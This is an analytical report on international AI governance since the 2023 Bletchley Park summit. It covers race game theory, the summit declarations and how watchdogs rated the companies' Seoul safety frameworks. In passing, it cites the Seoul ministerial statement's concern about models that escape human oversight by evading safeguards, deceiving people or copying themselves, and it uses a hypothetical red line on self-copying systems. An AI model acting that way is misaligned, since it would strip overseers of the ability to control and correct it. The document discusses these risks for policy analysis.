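# International cooperation on frontier AI after the Bletchley Park summit: why it slowed and what non-governmental networks can do

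## What governments were trying to agree on, and how to judge progress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the ones that developers are about to build. A system that counts as frontier AI this year will be ordinary in two or three. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on the risks of frontier AI, and further summits followed. United Nations bodies and government testing institutes have since taken up parts of the same work, as have states in direct talks with each other.

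*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) broadly divides the worries into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with building biological and chemical weapons, and malfunction, which ranges from unreliable output to people losing the ability to control a system. Experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, but governments at Bletchley Park still included the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in their joint declaration (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

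### Why one state cannot manage the risk alone

Harm from AI crosses borders. People anywhere can misuse a model released in one country, and a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen spreads beyond the country that failed to prevent it. It is also hard for one government alone to check what developers do, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries.

Competition makes matters worse, because a government that slows its own developers may give the lead to someone else. When thousands of people called in October 2025 for a ban on building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

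Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this fear as a game in which two countries each choose to pause frontier development or to advance. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it would then have, minus a fixed amount for its choice. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, which the two share equally if they make the same choice and which otherwise goes to the one that advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2, so two pausing countries get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5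 each. Gan offers these values as illustrations, and no evidence fixes what survival or control is worth to a state. The result depends on the order of the payoffs. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

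Monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's example, if a country discovers its rival's secret development in time, it resumes its own, and the cheating country's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the advantage of cheating. That is surprisingly low, though about two in three secret advances would still succeed. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than 1.5, the difference in payoff between a mutual pause and a race. The cost rises over time because chips keep accumulating during a pause. A lagging country that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs fewer than six, so inspectors have less warning and must look harder. Gan's agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

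The countries in Gan's model play only one round. Repeated meetings give them another reason not to cheat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explains that even selfish players can build cooperation on reciprocity if they do not know when the game will end. One way is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side did last. With the numbers above, a country that cheats gains 0.7 once and then loses 1.5 in every later round in which both countries race. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) call this expectation of later rounds the "shadow of the future". They list it with shared interests and the number of players as the main influences on whether states cooperate. A regular summit strengthens this expectation a little, because a state that breaks its word has to face the others again.

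It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. If one secret advance decides the contest, there is no later round in which to punish it. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain when no single advance is decisive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, and finds that the threat of future racing can sustain restraint now. But the longer a firm can hide what it has built, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival responds, and the weaker the threat becomes. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. If so, meetings would achieve rather little without some way to see what laboratories are building.

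Not everyone agrees that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state which fears losing control of AI enough will want to stop for its own sake. In part of their model, both states prefer a joint pause, and each fails to pause only because it doubts the other will. Gan's formula gives a rough sense of how close the two models are. If the chance of catastrophe from a lone advance rises from 20 to 35 per cent and everything else stays the same, the payoff from advancing alone drops from 3.2 to 2.45, just below the payoff from a mutual pause. Neither country would then want to break a pause that the other was keeping, although neither would start one alone.

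At the other extreme, there may be nothing to cooperate about. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners do better than two careful ones until the risk of disaster passes roughly 13 per cent. Whether governments see a reason to cooperate therefore depends partly on how large they believe the risk is. Joint scientific work has a practical purpose because it can inform those beliefs. A government unconvinced of the risk may refuse a deal without being reckless or confused.

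### The forms that cooperation can take

Shared science requires the least from governments, because researchers from many countries assess the same evidence and nobody has to make commitments. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, do much of the technical work. Several have since changed their names.

A non-binding declaration is a text that states endorse without legal duties or penalties. States can agree on one in months and abandon it just as quickly. Companies can also make promises, which matters because they, rather than governments, usually own the most capable systems. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made voluntarily at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These commitments centre on the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it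 does when it finds them.

Treaties legally bind states. Some are framework conventions, which set general duties and leave the details for later. The Council of Europe adopted one on AI and human rights in 2024. Researchers have drafted more ambitious treaties for frontier risk. Scholefield and colleagues propose that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power should face audits by a network of safety institutes, which could order a halt. Even supporters of a treaty disagree about which systems it should cover. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put the lowest threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

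A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states or companies agree must never be allowed. It can appear in any of these forms, from a sentence in a declaration to a treaty ban. Some advocates see the forms as stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a path that starts with information sharing and joint declarations, moves to joint trials of verification by the United States and China, and ends with a formal agreement. States may follow such a path, but nothing pushes them to, and a government can sign a declaration because it wants to go no further.

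The summit series has worked mainly with declarations, company promises and shared science. Its meetings are:

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: November 2023
- Seoul, South Korea: May 2024
- Paris, France: February 2025
- New Delhi, India: February 2026
- Geneva, Switzerland: planned for June 2027

### Who else takes part

Governments share this work with non-governmental networks, which are groups of organisations or individuals outside government and business that work together across borders on one issue. Four kinds of network matter for AI.

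Campaign coalitions unite many groups behind a single demand, as the campaign to ban landmines did in the 1990s. They may lobby officials privately or pressure them through the press and the public. Scientists' networks rely on expertise and a reputation for neutrality. Rietig (2011), in *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, found that climate negotiators valued academics because they did not seem to be promoting a position. A scientist who starts campaigning may therefore lose some of the trust that gave them access to negotiators.

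Unofficial dialogues, also called track-two diplomacy, bring together experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. These experts can explore ideas that an official could not raise without appearing to make an offer. Watchdogs check whether governments and companies keep their promises, and publish their findings. Watchdogs have a long record in other fields. *Civil society in global health policymaking*, for example, describes groups that collect data and report on how governments carry out health policy.

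None of these networks can sign international agreements, so they have to work through states. Natorski concludes that states still make the decisive choices about agendas, negotiations and implementation, even though AI diplomacy looks open to everyone.

### Measuring momentum

Momentum means progress from one meeting to the next. Five measures give a reasonable picture of it:

- **Which states take part.** The United States and China matter most, because the leading developers are there. Middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that are neither of those two, can keep a process going or host it. The Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, holds most of the people whom AI will affect.
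- **How central frontier risk is.** It may fill the agenda or shrink to one session among dozens.
- **How specific the promises are.** Nobody can break a promise to "support safe AI". A company can very visibly break a promise to publish a safety framework by a given date.
- **What follow-up bodies exist.** A panel, an institute or a secretariat can carry on working between summits.
- **Whether states and companies keep their promises.**

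The measures can move in opposite directions. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, point out that a summit confined to advanced AI can make concentrated progress but may look preoccupied with dangers, while a broader agenda draws in more participants but risks diluting the work. A summit can therefore gain participants and lose focus at the same time, so calling it simply a success or a failure would leave out part of the result.

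Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, also count the early summits' regular schedule among their strengths. A regular schedule can help by setting deadlines, as when the companies promised in Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris. But the memo drew on a workshop with people who had organised the summits, and diplomats can go on meeting long after a process has stopped producing anything. Regular meetings count as progress only when something happens on the other four measures or when promises come due.

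### Measuring the influence of networks

A network can influence governments a little or a lot. The steps form a rough ladder:

1. The issue gets onto the agenda, the list of matters that governments formally discuss. Political scientists call this agenda-setting.
2. The network's wording or idea enters an agreed text.
3. A government or company makes a specific promise.
4. Someone checks the promise and publishes the result.
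5. The network keeps rivals in contact when their governments withdraw.

The last step is somewhat different from the others. An unofficial dialogue may keep two countries' experts talking for years without contributing any wording to a declaration, and that could still prove the most useful thing any network does. The lower steps are probably easier. *NGO Influence at UN Negotiations* (Klohn, 2012) cites a United Nations survey from the 1990s in which 73 per cent of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) were pleased with their success in defining problems for conferences. The same survey report suggested that civil society had done better at setting agendas than at getting results. However, these are the organisations' opinions of themselves and need to be checked against outside evidence.

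Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, who study environmental politics, developed a method for identifying influence. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) defines a group as having influence when it deliberately passes on information that changes what negotiators do, so being present is not enough. Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain that studies of green groups often confuse influence with access, activity or resources. The 2009 Copenhagen climate conference shows why the distinction matters. About 20,000 members of civil society took part, Rietig reports, but a small group of states then set aside the prepared text and drafted an accord themselves.

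The method looks for changes in five things: how people understand the issue, what is on the agenda, what positions the key states take, what procedures the final agreement creates, and what it requires. In Betsill and Corell's version, set out in their 2008 book *NGO Diplomacy*, a group had low influence if it tried but changed none of these, moderate influence if it shaped the negotiations, and high influence if its work also had a traceable effect on the outcome. Researchers are meant to combine documents, interviews and observation, because campaigners tend to exaggerate their influence and officials tend to play it down.

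Three kinds of evidence matter most when applying this to AI. In a hypothetical case, a coalition publishes a call for a red line on AI systems that copy themselves, and five months later a summit declaration contains similar words.

The first test is timing. A call must come before the change it is credited with, and early enough to influence it. Rietig found that academics had the most effect before a government had settled its national position, so a petition delivered on the opening morning of a summit is unlikely to have affected the final text.

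Then there has to be a documented link, such as a draft that the coalition sent to the host, a delegate who remembers using it, or a minister who cites it. Matching words alone prove little, because both sides may have taken them from the same scientific report. Political scientists use the term "process tracing" for following each step from message to decision.

The hardest part is judging what would probably have happened without the coalition. The host government may already have wanted the red line and welcomed the coalition as political cover. Three companies may also have asked for it. If the declaration would have read the same anyway, the coalition did not influence it, even if its timing and contacts were good.

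Betsill and Corell built their method for treaty negotiations, which leave a long paper trail of draft texts, national statements and daily bulletins. AI summits leave much less, because the host leads the drafting, officials settle a good deal in private, and the success of an unofficial dialogue may depend on nobody writing about it. Gaps in the record therefore often leave open whether a network influenced the outcome, and are not grounds for crediting it or for concluding that it failed.

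## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the agreements of 2023 and 2024

In 2018, five years before the Bletchley Park summit, a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global meeting on AI ethics. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the United Kingdom could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the next month, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", and the summit's final text came very close to that.

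### How Britain brought China in

Whether to invite China was a harder question. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote asking him to withdraw the invitation, according to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. Japan thought it was too early to involve China and wanted "like-minded countries" to reach a consensus first, the researcher Huw Roberts noted in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

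When the government announced China's invitation, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly said that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as VOA reported in *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Roberts made the same case in more detail, arguing that like-minded countries could already meet without China in the G7 and the Council of Europe. Roberts also argued that if Western developers stopped their models from giving out dangerous biological information while Chinese developers did not, people could use the Chinese models.

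As a compromise, Britain included China openly on the first day but did not list it among the participants in the second day's smaller meeting. China said it had attended that meeting anyway, according to the Reuters report *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023). Hall and Ray's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, was in the closed-door sessions. Although China had helped to describe the dangers of AI, it was not among the ten countries that joined the EU and leading companies on the second day in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* statement (2023), which set out a plan for testing models.

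Relations between China and the United States were poor. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Wu told the opening session that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Henshall and Gordon (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to the chip limits. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which some Western experts had begun to see as a danger.

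### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the text on 1 November, and the UK Government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand joined a year later.

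The governments counted general-purpose models as frontier AI, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. They expected the danger to come from deliberate misuse or from systems that do not act as people intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might make disinformation worse. The Declaration also mentions bias, privacy and fairness, but the joint agenda at the end is about frontier risk.

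Under that agenda, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". The governments gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a call on developers to submit their models for safety testing. The actual wording is weaker, because it does not specify who should do the testing or what should happen if a model fails.

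The signatories also created no new organisation and set no deadline except to meet again in 2024. They did not mention slowing development or military AI, although the philosopher John Tasioulas, writing in the RUSI collection, had called treaties on military uses that threaten mass loss of life an urgent priority. They did not try to define how dangerous a model would have to be before someone should hold it back.

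### Two texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two political texts, which accounts of the summit sometimes confuse.

National leaders met by video on the first day and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU took part, the same group that had issued the testing statement at Bletchley Park. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", supported cooperation between AI safety institutes and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies had just made.

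Ministers from a larger group met in person the next day, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes frontier risk much more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had referred to the second risk only as "issues of control".

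The agenda had still broadened. Only six of the thirteen paragraphs in the body of the statement are about safety, and the others cover topics such as low-power chips, small companies' access to AI and the digital divide. CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. But Brookings, in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, points out that the Seoul texts contain few next steps on innovation or inclusivity. At this stage, most of the practical commitments were still about safety.

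### The unfinished work on thresholds

The most ambitious item in the ministerial statement was a plan to identify thresholds of severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous to build or release without extra protection. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses a threshold when it enables people with ordinary biology training to complete steps towards a weapon that they could not complete with a search engine.

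To set such a threshold, governments have to choose which capabilities matter, find tests that measure them, agree what result is too high, and judge how far safeguards reduce the danger. The ministers listed other factors that might count, including how well the safeguards resist attack, who uses the model and how widely it spreads. A model that is acceptable in a closed laboratory could therefore be unacceptable if anyone can download it for free.

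Shared thresholds would have been useful because the companies had promised in Seoul to set their own. Without a common standard, outsiders have difficulty showing that a company has set its threshold too high.

British ministers presented the plan as a firm commitment. "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe," said Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signed text is more cautious. The ministers who signed it planned to work with companies, academics and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but did not promise to agree on anything by then.

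Governments do not seem to have agreed on thresholds before the Paris summit. In autumn 2024 Brookings still listed such an agreement among the things that a network of safety institutes would need. Shortly before Paris, Velasco and colleagues, who had consulted organisers of the earlier summits, listed the summits' achievements as including the companies' promises, the scientific report and the new institutes, but no thresholds agreed by governments. This evidence is indirect, and officials may have exchanged unpublished drafts, but developers could not have learned from those where to stop.

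Failure was probably more likely because ministers named no government or organisation to write the proposals and the summits had no secretariat to follow up. Sunak, who had started the summit series, lost office in July 2024. His successor's government still supported safety work, so the change of government is at most part of the explanation.

### Why China did not sign

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, mostly because it was not invited to the session where leaders adopted the text. CSIS reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Accounts of the summit often say instead that China declined to sign. Ritchie and colleagues write that it "refrained", and Brookings treats the missing signature as significant.

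The ministerial statement is better evidence of a choice. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, according to the UK Government, but China is not on the official list of signatories. (The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* has Chinese representatives signing it, which that list contradicts.)

Brookings calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that China may not want to endorse a Western-centred approach to AI governance. This would fit the Seoul Declaration, in which the leaders pledged to protect "democratic values". It is a less convincing explanation for the ministerial statement, which omits that phrase and goes only a little further on human rights than the text China had accepted at Bletchley Park. The practical content had changed more. Ministers now supported outside evaluation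 of frontier models, shared thresholds, and a leading role for safety institutes in a network that China was not part of. China may have been unwilling to endorse a testing system that other countries were designing, but this is a guess.

It would also be wrong to read too much into China's absence from the Seoul list. Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park and are not on the list either. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the commitments companies made in Seoul, and Brookings thinks Beijing approved this to test the reaction. China then signed the declaration at the next summit, in Paris.

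### How much momentum there was

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on a description of frontier risk, promised to meet again and commissioned a scientific report. They met again in Seoul within seven months, and the scientists published an interim report just before that summit. Other results were still only announcements. The agreement on testing, for instance, lacked details, and its value depended on whether companies would give governments access.

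Some of the announcements may have owed little to the summit. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before it began, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American safety institute in her opening remarks. The summit gave both governments a good occasion for such news.

On the five measures of momentum, the two summits compare as follows.

| Measure | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
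|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the United States and China | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement; China attended but did not sign |
| Place of frontier risk | The main subject | One of three themes, but described in more detail |
| Specific promises | A further meeting in 2024 | Company safety frameworks due by Paris; governments to aim for threshold proposals |
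| Follow-up bodies | A scientific report; British and American institutes | A planned network of institutes; no secretariat |
| Promises kept | Governments met again and the interim report appeared | No sign of the threshold proposals; company promises fell due later |

The Seoul summit went further than Bletchley Park on specific promises and follow-up bodies, but participation was weaker and the focus was less clear. The companies' promises could be checked at the Paris summit. The governments had also set themselves a task with a deadline, but it seems to have lapsed.

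Sceptics think there was never much momentum to lose. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismisses the Declaration as "commonplace platitudes" that add nothing to earlier principles from UNESCO and the OECD. In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Forrester analyst Martha Bennett said the Declaration would have no real effect on regulation, and she found more substance in the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct. Hall and Ray, who were more favourable overall, suggested that 27 countries may find it easier to unite over vague long-term risks than over disputes such as copyright or election disinformation.

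Defenders reply that the signatures mattered more than the wording. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose head of AI policy attended, called it "no small accomplishment" to have American and Chinese officials discuss shared problems on one stage. Both countries had already endorsed one AI text, the G20's AI principles, in 2019. The UNESCO text is a weaker precedent than the Lowy Institute suggests, because the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted it in 2021. At Bletchley Park, the two rivals agreed in writing for the first time that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm.

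The sceptics are right that this required almost nothing of the signatories, so it reveals little about what they would give up. Whether it could lead to more depends on whether rivals can separate one issue from the rest of their relationship. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall and Gordon that they can, and pointed to the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 despite their hostility. Drexel doubted it, saying that American diplomats complain that China subordinates common problems such as climate change to its wider contest with the United States. Six months later China did not sign the first summit text that gave governments joint technical work to finish by a set date. That fits Drexel's view somewhat better than Trager's, though a single missing signature is weak evidence.

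## The companies' safety promises at Seoul and who checked them

The companies' promises in Seoul went well beyond anything governments had accepted for themselves. Each company was to publish its safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, but no government or international body was responsible for checking whether it did.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered clauses. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Each company promised to:

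- **I.** assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- **II.** set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close its models come;
- **III.** explain which safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
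- **IV.** set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- **V.** keep investing in its ability to do all this;
- **VI.** assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work;
- **VII.** publish how it is carrying out the other clauses, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
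- **VIII.** explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework.

Clause IV is the strongest because it commits a company to stop if it cannot make a model safe enough, with no exception for what competitors are doing. Clause VIII is among the weakest, since a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

The text also lets companies depart from any of the eight commitments, because they may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. Governments have a mainly advisory role. Companies should take input on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate" and share with them some of what they cannot publish.

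When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry on the day of the announcement whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). There was already some reason for doubt. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access.

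### Who signed and who published

The UK government announced sixteen signatories:

- **North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Europe:** Mistral AI
- **Middle East:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- **Asia:** Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI, which now uses the name Z.ai

The UK government last added signatories to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Later signatories include the American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed, but they and Z.ai signed a separate set of Chinese commitments from a research institute under the industry ministry.

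Twelve of these twenty companies have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in mid-2026, well over a year after the deadline.

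### How outsiders checked

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker days after the deadline. It graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and on the quality of their policies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. According to the summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. A company could apparently meet every requirement and still get a mediocre grade, because the Midas Project found the thresholds vague even in the better frameworks.

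SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses only the frameworks, but in far more detail. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that its July 2025 round used 65 criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then applied these criteria to all twelve published frameworks. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention it, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment, and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider".

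Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. These low figures partly reflect the choice of yardstick, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on each criterion, and the answer was 51 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore in things that at least one competitor has already promised to do. (SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, and these scores predate the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.)

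The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and each company's overall score is its average across the six areas. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

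The Future of Life Institute's two earlier rounds, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from July and a second edition from December, allow a rough comparison over time.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Public framework | SaferAI, 2025 | Index, July 2025 | Index, Dec 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
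| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | – | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Small changes in score mean little, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert in 2026. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much more, though the new indicators may explain part of those drops.

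The two ratings also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI judged only what each framework commits the company to, and Google DeepMind's relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also gives credit for research and testing. SaferAI's rating is the better measure of what a company has promised.

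Neither group is a neutral auditor. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the index's experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though no company promised in Seoul to do so. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly and leave safety controls to the businesses using them. That may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

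Both groups also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and then ignores them.

### xAI as a worked example

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed in Seoul but had only a draft framework in METR's list. It published the final version in August 2025, six months late.

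On clause I, xAI tests its models, but one of the index's experts found "gaping holes" in the tests, such as a lack of data on whether the models can do AI research.

xAI's record on clause II is mixed. It defines the events it wants to prevent as those causing more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind and Meta give no such figures. But a developer also needs to know which test results would show that a model could cause such an event. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft but removed them from the final version. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. Removing the thresholds meant that nobody could hold xAI to them afterwards, though the timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results.

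Under clause III, xAI identifies five steps in making biological or chemical weapons for which its models must not give detailed help. It says little else about safeguards, and its score of 5 per cent for risk treatment is the lowest of the twelve companies. On clause IV, the index's experts found no procedure that links a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI names no person or committee with authority over such decisions, which leaves clause VI largely unfulfilled. On clause VII, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report of a model's test results), although it had promised to share them.

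SaferAI gave xAI 22 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 5 for treating them and 16 for governance, for an average of 16. The first two scores are above the median, partly because xAI published concrete threat scenarios. Judging by these scores, xAI describes catastrophic risks fairly well but has promised little about preventing them.

### How companies weakened the promise to stop

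The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing regardless of what other companies did. Under the third version of its policy, from February 2026, it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

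These companies have not clearly broken the Seoul commitments. Clause IV has no exception for competitors, so releasing an unsafe model because a rival had done so would violate it. But the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and those revisions are easier to call breaches.

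The companies have a serious argument that they face the same dilemma as the countries in Gan's model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

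Conditions of this kind can still weaken safeguards. If each company ties its safeguards to those of the others, one company that relaxes its own gives the rest a reason to do the same, and it can then cite their changes to justify relaxing further. Standards could fall a long way without any company breaking its own policy.

### Parts of the promises that became law

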